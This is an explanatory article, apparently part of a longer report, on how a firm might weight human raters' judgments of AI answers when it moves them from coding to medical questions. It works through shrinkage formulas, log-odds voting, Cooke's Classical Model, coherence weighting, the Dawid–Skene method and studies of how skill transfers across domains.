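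The rule assumes two equally likely options, independent errors and known accuracies. The discount is needed because the coding star's accuracy in the new domain has to be estimated. An average rater, at 70%, has a weight of 0.85. Taking the star's 86% at face value would give a weight of 1.82, or 2.1 times the average rater's. The discounted estimate of 75% gives 1.09, or 1.3 times.

The choice of weight can decide a vote. Suppose the star rates medical answers with two average raters. With a relative weight of 2.1, the star outvotes the other two combined and decides every question, and the panel is right about 75% of the time. With a relative weight of 1.3, the panel follows the majority and is right about 80% of the time. Using the coding score without adjustment would therefore lower the panel's accuracy by more than five percentage points.

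*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies how to weight raters when their accuracies have to be estimated from a limited number of scored questions. No rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies, but if the firm knows how accuracy is distributed among its raters, the best weight is the log-odds of the shrunken estimate. Weights based on the raw score can be badly wrong on a short test, because a rater who gets five out of five has infinite log-odds and outvotes everyone else.

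Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five experts whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Log-odds weights from raw scores needed about 60 scored questions per expert to beat the much cruder rule of weighting each expert by their score minus one half. Weights from shrunken estimates beat both at every test length.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If three average raters copy an answer about a drug from the same web page, the rule gives that answer odds of almost 13 to 1, or a 93% chance of being right, when the raters are really one source with an accuracy of 70%. AI judges may share errors too. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose errors are related, finding the best rule within each group, and giving each group a single weight based on its accuracy. They also describe an extreme case in which one of three voters is certain to be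 wrong, though nobody knows which, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong.

### What the record is worth in gold questions

Another way to value the coding record is to ask how many medical gold questions would tell the firm as much about the rater. A test of m medical questions has a reliability of m / (m + k), where k = mean_B × (1 − mean_B) / sd_B², or about 33 here. Setting this equal to r² × R gives

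m = k × r²R / (1 − r²R).

With r at 0.5, the 50 coding questions are worth about six medical ones. The table shows how the results change with r.

| Correlation r | Estimate for medicine | Weight relative to an average rater | Worth of 50 coding questions, in medical questions | Worth of an endless coding record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 1.11 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
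| 0.5 | 74.8% | 1.29 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 77.7% | 1.48 | 20.7 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 79.7% | 1.61 | 50 | no limit |

Adding coding questions to a rater's record soon stops improving the estimate of their medical accuracy. If the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.5, even knowing a rater's coding accuracy exactly is worth only 11 medical questions, because how coding relates to medicine is still uncertain. Medical statisticians face the same limit when they use an old trial to predict the result of a new one. In a model from *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, the variance of the prediction is 2τ² + σ_H², where τ² measures how much true effects vary between trials and σ_H² is the sampling error of the old trial. A larger old trial would reduce σ_H² but not 2τ².

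A record from another domain is also worth fewer gold questions when raters differ more. If the standard deviation across raters were 16 points instead of 8, an unlimited coding record would be worth fewer than three medical questions at the same correlation, because each medical question would better distinguish good raters from bad ones.

Six medical questions may not cost much. The firm has to pay physicians to write and agree on them, but it can then give them to every rater, as long as the answers don't leak. For a firm with thousands of raters, a short medical test is probably a better use of money than a longer coding test.

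*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a voting system that relies entirely on such tests. Before a vote, participants write and review questions about the issue, and each person then answers some of them. The score sets that person's weight on this issue only, within fixed limits. The paper's numerical examples assume ten questions per person. By the figures above, ten medical questions would give the firm more information about a rater's medical accuracy than 50 coding questions would.

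Manfredi proves that when people differ in accuracy, giving more weight to the better-informed raises the average strength of the group's signal toward the right answer. This doesn't guarantee more correct decisions, because unequal weights can also make the total noisier. In numerical examples with 501 voters, decisions improved, mostly when the average voter was close to 50% accurate.

But limiting weights doesn't replace shrinkage. In one version of the system, someone who gets ten out of ten right has a weight of 4.6, whereas shrinkage with the firm's figures would give 1.2. That version can also penalize people who know something. Someone who gets six of ten four-option questions right has a normalized score of 0.47 after the system corrects for guessing, and any score below 0.5 makes their vote count against the option they chose.

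### Estimating the correlation

To estimate r, the firm has to score the same raters in both domains. It then divides the observed correlation by √(R_A × R_B) to correct for luck, as in the estimate for Tetlock's experts. If the raters answer 50 questions in each domain and both reliabilities are 0.60, a true correlation of 0.5 will produce an observed correlation of about 0.3.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 27 raters and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% range for the corrected correlation r runs from about −0.15 to just over 1, so the data rule out almost nothing. With 400 raters, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.64. Sinharay and colleagues note that corrected correlations can exceed 1, typically because a score is unreliable.

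In *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a version of the discount formula that handles several old domains at once. They tested their method on two small groups of volunteers, 27 and 35 people, who answered yes-or-no questions about pictures. The first group's old domains were elephants, clownfish and planes, and its new domain was petunias.

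On the first ten petunia questions, accuracy averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 17 points. But luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points on a test that short, so the standard deviation of the volunteers' true accuracies was probably much smaller, perhaps 7 points. Using 17 as sd_B in the formula would more than double the effect of an old record.

Adding old domains helps most when they aren't closely related to each other. Suppose the firm knows a rater's true accuracy in coding and law, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in medicine. Coding alone explains 25% of the variance in medical accuracy. Adding law raises that to 33% if coding and law are themselves correlated at 0.5, and to 50% if they are uncorrelated. Knowing coding accuracy alone is worth 11 gold questions, and adding law raises that to 16 in the first case and 33 in the second.

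Correlations between school subjects can be very high. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for when a score on one part of a test is worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues applied them to a test for future primary school teachers, which had 30 questions each on language, mathematics, social studies and science. The total score predicted a person's true science score better than the science score itself did, explaining 79% of the variance instead of 72%. Mathematics was the only subject whose own score was a better predictor than the total. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no part for which this was true.

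This is encouraging for transfer, but the total includes the science questions, and everyone answered all four parts in the same format. The firm's raters would be moving to a subject many of them have never studied. The firm could average the correlations between subjects it has already scored, such as coding, mathematics and law, and use the result as a first guess for medicine. If those correlations vary widely, it should have little confidence in the guess.

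### Updating weights as answers arrive

Once physicians start to check some of the medical answers, the firm can update its estimates. Before any medical results, the pool's average counts like 33 medical questions and the coding record adds about six more, so the star starts with the equivalent of 39 questions at 75%. If the star then gets six of ten real medical questions right, the estimate becomes

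(39 × 0.75 + 6) / (39 + 10) ≈ 72%.

After 100 medical questions, the starting estimate would have only 28% of the influence.

This method depends on the assumptions about bell curves and independent questions. Computer scientists have developed another method that needs no statistical assumptions. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) extended a rule by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that multiplies each source's weight by a factor based on how well it has just done.

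In the simplest version, each rater states a probability, and the firm uses the weighted average. Once the answer is known, the firm multiplies each rater's weight by the probability the rater gave to the correct answer, then divides by the probability the average gave to it. If the loss on each question is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the average's total loss can exceed the best rater's by at most ln N, where N is the number of raters. For 100 raters that limit is about 4.6, however many questions they answer.

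These weights move toward the rater with the best record, and they guarantee that the pool won't do much worse than that rater. Log-odds voting instead gains accuracy by combining many people's independent judgments, so a good vote can do better than the best rater.

Most raters answer only some of the questions. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues adapted the method to sources that can abstain, which they called specialists. Specialists that skip a question keep their weights, while those that answer it have their combined weight redistributed according to how well they predicted. Suppose three raters each have a weight of one third, and only two answer a question. One gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4. Each of their weights is multiplied by that rater's probability and divided by the average, 0.6, so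 the weights become 0.44 and 0.22. The third rater's stays at 0.33. On the questions a given rater answered, the pool's loss stays close to that rater's loss.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a version for raters who give only a verdict. If 60% of the weight is on the correct answer and the learning rate is 0.5, the update multiplies the weights of raters who were right by 1.2 and the weights of raters who were wrong by 0.7.

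The specialist method doesn't discount a record for a change of subject. Suppose two raters start with equal weights, and on each of 50 coding questions one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.7. The first rater's weight is then about 800 times the second's, and the ratio is the same when they both reach their first medical question. The firm can prevent this by treating each rater as two specialists, one for coding and one for medicine, but then a rater's coding record has no effect on its weight in medicine.

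As a compromise, if the firm keeps a separate medical pool, it can give strong coders somewhat larger starting weights. The pool's loss can exceed a given rater's by at most ln(1 / the rater's starting weight). In a pool of 100, raising the best medical rater's starting weight from 1% to 5% lowers this limit from 4.6 to 3.0. If the coding record is misleading and the best medical rater starts at 0.5%, the limit rises only to 5.3. A modest head start for good coders therefore adds fairly little risk, provided that physicians keep checking enough medical answers to correct it.

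## Does weighting by a borrowed record improve a pooled judgment?

The discount formula gives the firm a sensible weight for each coding rater, but a weighted panel may not get more medical questions right than a simple majority vote. Weighting helps only if the weights differ enough to change some of the panel's decisions and those changes are right more often than wrong.

*Using cross-domain expertise to aggregate judgments when within-domain expertise is unknown* (Howe, Martinie and Wilkening, 2024) compares pooling methods that ignore people's past performance with methods that weight people by their performance, either on other questions from the same domain or on questions from a different one. Its three experiments used questions about art, science and sport and a test of emotional intelligence.

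Weights from the same domain generally gave the most accurate pooled answers, but weights from another domain did just as well in some circumstances. The firm can therefore sometimes use a borrowed record in place of one from the domain itself.

The two kinds of weight can tie for different reasons, though. The borrowed record may be as informative as one from the target domain, which can happen if it is much longer. With the firm's figures and a correlation of 0.5 between the domains, 500 coding questions predict a rater's medical accuracy about as well as ten medical questions do. A tie can also occur because neither kind of weight improves much on an unweighted pool, or because both records do little more than identify careless participants, like the firm's random clickers.

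### Cooke's Classical Model

The best-known way to weight experts by a record is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. It relies on calibration questions, which are gold questions from the experts' own field, and the experts give ranges instead of single answers.

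Suppose the firm wants three pharmacists to estimate what percentage of patients have a certain side effect. For this question and for ten calibration questions, each pharmacist gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 50% chance for the middle one (the median), and a 95% chance for the highest.

These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated pharmacist, about 5% of the true values should fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the top one. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the model calculates

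2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

This is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least this far off by chance.

The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the full range of plausible answers. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the informativeness score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. This example uses invented informativeness scores and a cutoff of 0.05.

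| Pharmacist | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 64% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fall outside them, so C has no influence on the result. The difference between A and B is much less convincing. B's calibration score fell from 0.83 to 0.31 because one true value was just above B's range instead of just inside it, and with only ten questions this could easily be luck.

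Scoring probabilities also lets the model compare very different questions. The magazine Resources points out that being three years out on the age of a Boeing 737 isn't the same as being three years out on your youngest daughter's. The model accounts for this by scoring each error by how likely it was under the expert's own range.

Finally, the model takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example of why this is better than averaging the experts' best guesses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few guesses were very high, but the median of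 their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weighting.

### Do Cooke's weights work on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit a set of questions will look good on those questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights on 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest. A study with ten questions has 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all of them. They tested 33 studies with 320 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies.

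Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about twice in ten million tries. On average, the performance-weighted pool's combined score for calibration and informativeness was 1.63 times that of the equal-weight pool. The improvement depended heavily on having an excellent expert. The ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 in the others.

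The weighted pools had better combined scores because their ranges were narrower, but they were less well calibrated. On the held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal-weight pools. Narrower ranges are valuable to someone planning for a rise in sea level, who needs a range that is both well calibrated and narrow. They matter less to the firm, which mostly needs to know which of two answers is better.

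Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the pooled medians came to the true values. Performance-weighted distributions reduced the typical error by about 39% compared with the simple average of the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues reported this as a 65% reduction, but the 65% comes from the simple average's error being 1.65 times as large. Pooling the distributions with equal weights reduced the error by about 32%, so most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

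Still, the differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members. If the experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels would look much like the original ones. But the best experts in the original panels did better than the best in the shuffled ones, and the original members differed more from one another, with odds of at least a million to one against luck. The test doesn't show how long the differences last. An expert who was tired or in a hurry that day would do badly on many questions, which would look the same as a lasting lack of skill.

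*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) raises a more basic objection to the Classical Model, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of what an expert knows is so hard to construct. Calibration questions need known answers, but analysts usually want expert judgment on questions without them. A volcanologist might be good at recalling the size of past eruptions and bad at predicting the next one. Cross-validation can't show whether skill carries over to the questions analysts care about, because it only uses performance on some calibration questions to predict performance on others.

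So even within a single field, the weights may have to carry over from one kind of question to another. Carrying them over between fields, as the firm wants to do, is harder.

### Calibration questions from the wrong field

Researchers have also tried the Classical Model with many calibration questions from outside the experts' field. Good calibration questions are hard to write, so it would be useful if less relevant ones that are easier to write worked just as well.

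Weights based on experts' answers to irrelevant questions performed about as well as weights based on relevant ones, and both beat equal weights on the combined score. But neither beat equal weights on calibration, and the experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different domains. The researchers concluded that analysts who can't find relevant calibration questions should use equal weights.

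One possible explanation for the tie is that people who give narrow ranges in one field also give narrow ranges in others. Weights from any field would then favour these people, which would make the pool more informative but no more accurate. Similarly, if the firm asked its raters for confidence levels, it might learn from the coding record which raters have a certain style of answering, but little about who knows the most medicine.

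### Weighting people by their coherence

The firm could also look for signs of good judgment in the medical answers themselves. Coherence weighting scores people on whether their probabilities are consistent with each other, so it needs only two or more logically related questions, not a track record or correct answers.

For example, the firm might ask a rater how likely it is that two drugs are safe together and later ask how likely it is that they aren't. The two answers should add up to 100%. If the rater says 70% and 50%, the nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%, which means moving each answer by 10 points. The distance between the original pair and the consistent pair is

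√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

The firm could then set the rater's weight to e^(−β × distance), which gives a perfectly coherent rater a weight of 1. A higher β penalizes inconsistency more. This rater's weight is 0.49 when β is 5 and 0.06 when β is 20.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Besides changing the weights, they adjusted each person's probabilities to make them consistent, as with the 60% and 40% above, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the weights.

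*The wisdom of the coherent* (2024) uses data from six earlier experiments to examine why the method works, and finds evidence for two explanations. In some tasks, following the rules of probability is a large part of getting the right answer. For example, the breast cancer problem that Mellers and colleagues gave to superforecasters includes all the medical facts. In other tasks, coherence is only a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will probably answer two versions of the question consistently, while someone who is guessing may not.

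Questions about drug interactions are mostly of this other kind, and here coherence can mislead. A rater who answers 50% to everything is perfectly coherent but adds no information. A rater with an outdated belief about warfarin can also be perfectly coherent while being 95% sure that a combination is safe and 5% sure that it isn't. *The wisdom of the coherent* found that coherence weighting sometimes makes the pool less accurate, especially when the weights very strongly favour the most coherent people. So the firm should keep β low, at least until it has some medical answers to check the weights against.

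### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The baseline for all these methods is the simple average, which needs no data about the sources. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace it to Francis Galton, who found in 1907 that the unweighted average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. They report that more advanced methods, including weighting experts by past performance, have improved on equal weights only marginally.

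The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). He was combining measurements rather than people's judgments, but the problem is the same. In one of his examples, researchers predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten measures. Weights fitted to past students gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with new students' grades. Equal weights did slightly better, at 0.60. Economists have found the same thing with forecasts so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle.

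The puzzle is that good weights must exist. If some judges are better than others, a weighted average with the right weights will beat a simple one. But nobody knows the right weights, and estimates of them can be wildly wrong. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the formula for the best weights when there are two unbiased judges. If k is the first judge's typical error divided by the second's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the first judge's weight should be

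w₁ = (1 − ρk) / (1 + k² − 2ρk),

and the second judge gets the rest. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, which is plausible for people who read the same sources. If the judges are equally accurate, each should get half the weight. If the second judge's errors are 10% larger, the first should get 96%. If the first judge's errors are 10% larger, the first should get only 4%. If the first judge's errors are 20% smaller, the first should get 140% and the second minus 40%.

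With 20 past judgments from each judge, luck alone would typically shift the estimated ratio of their errors by about 10%. A firm using this formula could easily give almost all the weight to the worse judge.

Votes have a similar problem. Suppose five of the firm's raters have true medical accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and they err independently. A simple majority is right 84.0% of the time, and the best possible weights raise this to 85.4%. The weights change the decision only when the best rater sides with the second-best or third-best against the other three.

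Knowing every rater's accuracy perfectly would raise the panel's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. If the firm assigned the same five weights at random, the panel would be right 80.4% of the time, a loss of 3.6 points. If a coding record ranked all the raters correctly 73% of the time and randomly otherwise, the gains and losses would cancel out.

Discounting the coding record removes most of this risk, but also most of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.5 between the domains and typical differences in coding scores, the five weights are so close that any three raters outvote any two, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. Borrowed weights are more useful when the panel is evenly split. If two raters disagree, following the better coder beats tossing a coin as long as the correlation is positive.

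*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) raises similar doubts about unequal weights, because groups rarely recognize expertise fully, and bias and correlated errors can distort the result. Both problems are likely to be worse with a borrowed record, since the firm would be estimating medical expertise from coding scores and would not know which raters tend to make the same medical mistakes.

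The Good Judgment Project's weighted formula did much better than a simple average, but the weights may not account for most of the improvement, because the formula also made the combined forecasts more extreme. The project also had years of scored questions about similar subjects, which made its weights more reliable than the firm's would be on the first day of medical work.

### Ways to use a record more cautiously

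A firm that doesn't trust precise weights can still use a record to choose raters, for example by picking the best ten out of a hundred and giving them equal votes. Huang and colleagues note that averaging a select group this way has worked well in practice. The firm then has to estimate only who belongs in the group, and a small error about the tenth-best rater does little harm. But if the record is short or comes from the wrong domain, the firm can still pick the wrong people.

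The firm could also estimate the weights for several related tasks together. *Global combinations of expert forecasts* notes that research on combining expert forecasts has treated each task separately, although machine learning researchers have known for over two decades that learning related tasks together can give better results. The paper adapts several existing methods to do this. With such a method, the firm could set weights for cardiology, oncology and general medicine together, so that a few scored answers in each would improve the weights for all three. It would still need some scored medical answers to start with.

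Sometimes no set of weights will help. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* finds that errors in experts' numerical guesses are often "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. One absurd guess can then ruin an average, and adding more experts may not bring it closer to the truth. The salmonella question was a mild case. Votes on which of two answers is better don't have this problem, because the worst a rater can do is choose the worse answer. If the firm asks for dosages or percentages, it should probably address extreme guesses before weights.

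### Testing whether there is enough data

Huang and colleagues offer a statistical test for deciding when to abandon equal weights. It assumes that the simple average is at least as accurate as the proposed weighted average, and rejects that assumption only if the past judgments provide strong enough evidence against it.

The user first estimates each judge's bias and variability, and how the judges' answers correlate with each other and with the truth. The weighted average will often look better on these estimates, but that may be luck. The test therefore finds the most likely true values of these quantities for which the simple average would still be better. It then calculates how surprising the actual data would be if those values were correct, given the number of past judgments. If the data would be very surprising (a probability below 5%, say), the user can switch to the weighted average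 with reasonable confidence. Otherwise the user keeps equal weights.

The test works for any number of judges and any weighting method, including methods that use only some of the judges. In simulations, it made fewer mistakes than cross-validation when there were few past judgments, especially if the proposed weights were far from equal. Huang and colleagues also applied it to the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters to find how many past forecasts different weighting methods needed before they could be trusted over a simple average. Before collecting data, a firm could use the test the same way to decide how many gold questions to buy.

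But the firm can't run the test on its coding records and apply the answer to medicine. With thousands of coding judgments, the test may well strongly reject equal weights, but only for coding, because it relies on past and future judgments coming from the same conditions. The firm has to try both coding weights and equal weights on medical questions with known answers to find out which do better there. It will need fewer questions than it would to set new weights, because it only has to compare two fixed sets. The comparison could still take hundreds of questions, since even the best possible weights gain only 1.4 percentage points on a panel of five.

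## Does a rater's record on one labelling task predict the next?

Gold questions are expensive, so many labelling projects have few or none and instead estimate each rater's reliability from how often the rater agrees with other raters. The firm may have only this kind of record for some of its coding work, such as judging whether code is easy to read, which no test can check. The firm should know what such a record measures before carrying it over to medicine.

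### How to score raters without an answer key

Many of the methods descend from one that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Suppose five raters judge whether each of eight pairs of drugs is safe (S) or unsafe (U) to take together, and nobody has checked the answers.

| Rater | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | S | U | U | S | U | S | S |
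| B | S | S | U | U | S | U | S | S |
| C | S | U | U | S | S | U | S | U |
| D | S | S | S | U | U | U | S | U |
| E | U | S | U | U | S | S | S | U |

The first step is to guess the answers, usually by majority vote. On question 8 the guess is U, because C, D and E outvote A and B. The second step is to score every rater against the guesses. A and B each match seven of the eight, and C, D and E each match six.

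The third step turns these scores into log-odds weights. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record keeps a perfect score from producing an infinite weight. A and B then each have an accuracy of 8/10 and a weight of 1.39, and the other three each have an accuracy of 7/10 and a weight of 0.85.

The raters vote again with these weights. Only the answer to question 8 changes. It becomes S because A and B have a combined weight of 2.77, against 2.54 for C, D and E. A and B match all eight of the new answers and the others match only five, so A and B now have a weight of 2.20 each and the others 0.41 each. Another vote changes nothing, and the procedure stops. A and B win question 8 because they agree with the majority on every other question, while C, D and E each disagree with it twice, on different questions.

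The full version keeps a probability for each possible answer instead of a single guess, and it separately estimates how often each rater calls a safe pair unsafe and how often they call an unsafe pair safe. This lets it make good use of a rater who is merely overcautious. But it can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses are bad.

Ibrahim and colleagues give error rates for three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

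| Data | Items | Workers | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Retrieval Conference | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

These gains are much bigger than borrowed weights are likely to give, because the method uses information about each rater from the same task it is applied to. But another method of this type, which needs every rater to label every item, got 49% of the textual entailment items wrong, compared with 10% for a majority vote.

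### When most raters share an error

B copying every answer from A would also explain the table of drug labels. If the firm removes B, A, with a weight of 1.39, can't outvote the other three, and the answer to question 8 goes back to U. The labels are the same whether or not B copied, so the firm can't tell from them which happened.

The procedure fails badly when a majority makes the same mistakes. Suppose C, D and E learned about blood thinners from the same outdated web page. They give the same wrong answer on four of eight questions, while A and B get all eight right. The answer C, D and E give wins every majority vote, so they each score eight out of eight and get a weight of 2.20. A and B each score four out of eight and get a weight of zero. Repeating the steps doesn't change the weights. If the web page were wrong about five questions, A and B would have negative weights, and their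 votes would count as evidence for the opposite answer.

Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. If every true answer were the opposite of what the firm believes, and every rater with an accuracy of p really had an accuracy of 1 − p, the raters would produce exactly the same labels. The method has to assume that raters are mostly right, and Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as prior knowledge that must come from outside the data.

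They also describe methods that find groups of similar raters from the labels alone and treat each group as a single voter, much as Shapley and Grofman suggested. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups. In the blood-thinner example, C, D and E would count as one source instead of three. But A and B also always agree with each other, so they would count as one too, and the vote would be tied. The firm could break the tie with a few gold questions.

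Agreement also depends on which items a rater gets. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether several language models gave them the same label. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell about as much.

If one expert labelled 80% easy texts and an equally good expert labelled 80% hard ones, the first would agree with colleagues about 86% of the time and the second about 67%. A firm that scored them by agreement alone would conclude that the second was much worse. Some versions of the Dawid–Skene model also estimate the difficulty of each item, but they must estimate more numbers from the same labels. A simpler precaution is to compare raters only on items of similar difficulty, using disagreement between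 language models to find the hard ones.

### From one task to another

Within a single task, raters seem to be consistent. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers who described images, answered questions about them, or verified other people's work. Individual workers' accuracy stayed roughly constant for as long as they did the task. (For the verification work, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the majority, so a stable shared error would look like stable accuracy.)

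A general record from many different tasks is less reassuring. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of documents. Each worker had completed more than 1,000 assignments, and employers had approved at least 99% of their work. Yet 62 failed a simple attention check. Perhaps employers approve nearly everything, which would make an approval rate very weak evidence of accuracy on any task.

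*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a method that transfers estimates of a worker's expertise from old tasks to a new one according to how similar the tasks seem. This makes the estimates more stable for workers who have done little of the new task.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea directly with two groups of volunteers, one of 27 and one of 35, who answered questions about pictures. The second group's old tasks were to recognize Peruvian lilies, red foxes and English marigolds, and its new task was to recognize Lenten roses. The researchers wanted to find the best seven people in the first group and the best nine in the second.

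In each round, everyone still taking part answers some training questions on the new task and then sees the right answers. A model treats each person's accuracies on the old and new tasks as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, the joint bell curve behind the discount formula, and updates its estimates. The weaker half then leaves, and the rest continue to the next round.

Sun and colleagues also modelled learning. In their formula, a person's accuracy after K training questions is

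1 / (1 + e^−(α ln(K + 1) − β)),

where α is how fast the person learns and β is how hard the task is. Someone with an α of 0.5 on a task with a β of zero starts at 50%, reaches 77% after ten questions and 85% after 30. The purpose is to avoid dropping people who start badly but learn quickly.

The table compares the accuracy of the people each method selected.

| How the method chose people | First group | Second group |
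|---|---|---|
| Same number of training questions for everyone, then take the best | 0.764 | 0.956 |
| Drop the weaker half each round | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| Regression on old records | 0.771 | 0.936 |
| Drop the weaker half, using old records too | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| The same, with learning | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Best possible choice | 0.914 | 1.000 |

Adding old records to the elimination rounds raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The selected people answered about 140 scored questions in the first group and 180 in the second, so these gains amount to one or two extra right answers. Luck alone would typically move the first group's score by about 3.5 points. Sun and colleagues would have needed roughly 27,000 answers for each method to reliably detect a true gain from 77% to 78%, if the methods had chosen different people.

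In the second group, the simplest method, which ignores old records, also did slightly better than elimination with old records. The samples are too small to show that this method is better or that old records help. Even the ceilings partly reflect luck, because they come from picking the people who turned out to do best on a short test.

The estimated correlations between tasks are more suggestive. Accuracy on petunias had a correlation of 0.69 with clownfish, 0.65 with elephants and 0.50 with planes. Accuracy on Lenten roses had a correlation of 0.68 with English marigolds, 0.23 with Peruvian lilies and 0.10 with red foxes. Peruvian lilies are also flowers, but Sun and colleagues point out that people can recognize them by colour, while recognizing marigolds and Lenten roses requires attention to the shape of the petals and stamens.

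If that is right, the firm should focus less on the name of a subject and more on what raters have to do. Checking the arithmetic in a dosage might be closer to checking code than to judging a description of symptoms. But with 35 people, an estimated correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The fitting procedure also began from random correlations between 0 and 1 and took only 50 small steps, so the final figures may partly reflect those starting values.

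Training had a far larger effect than selection. Average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.79 in the first group and from 0.65 to 0.85 in the second after ten questions with the answers revealed. Sun and colleagues calculate that the training is worthwhile once each person labels more than 2.3 real items per training question in the first group, or 3.3 in the second. A coding rater can't learn pharmacology from ten examples, the way people can learn to spot a petunia, but might quickly learn the mistakes that chatbots commonly make about drugs. The firm should therefore probably show raters the answers to some of its gold questions and keep the others secret for scoring.

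There is much more data on freelance work. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) studied over a million completed jobs on oDesk, a website where employers hired contractors for many kinds of task. They predicted how well a contractor would do from earlier feedback in each category of work and from the histories of similar contractors. Their predictions were up to 25% more accurate than baselines that used feedback more simply, and they concluded that such websites should show a different reputation score depending on the job. The outcome they predicted was the employer's satisfaction, which also depends on habits such as meeting deadlines. Those habits may carry over more easily than accuracy does, but the category of past work still mattered.

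### Experts outside their field

A degree is also a kind of record, and it can be a poor guide outside its field. GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, tested this with people who had doctoral training or were still completing it. They answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly in their own field. Outside it they managed only about a third, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. (The AI scores from 2023, when the best model tested did only slightly better than the outsiders, are now history.)

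Random guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, those who score two-thirds know about 56% of the answers, and those who score one-third know about 11%. So people with years of scientific training in one subject knew few of the answers to hard questions in another.

But Rein and colleagues looked for questions that outsiders couldn't answer by searching, and they rewarded question writers when outsiders failed. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, including most of those that people ask a chatbot about their medicines. GPQA also compares averages, which show how well groups scored but not whether the people who rank highest in one field also rank highest in another. The best physicists may still have been better than other physicists at biology.

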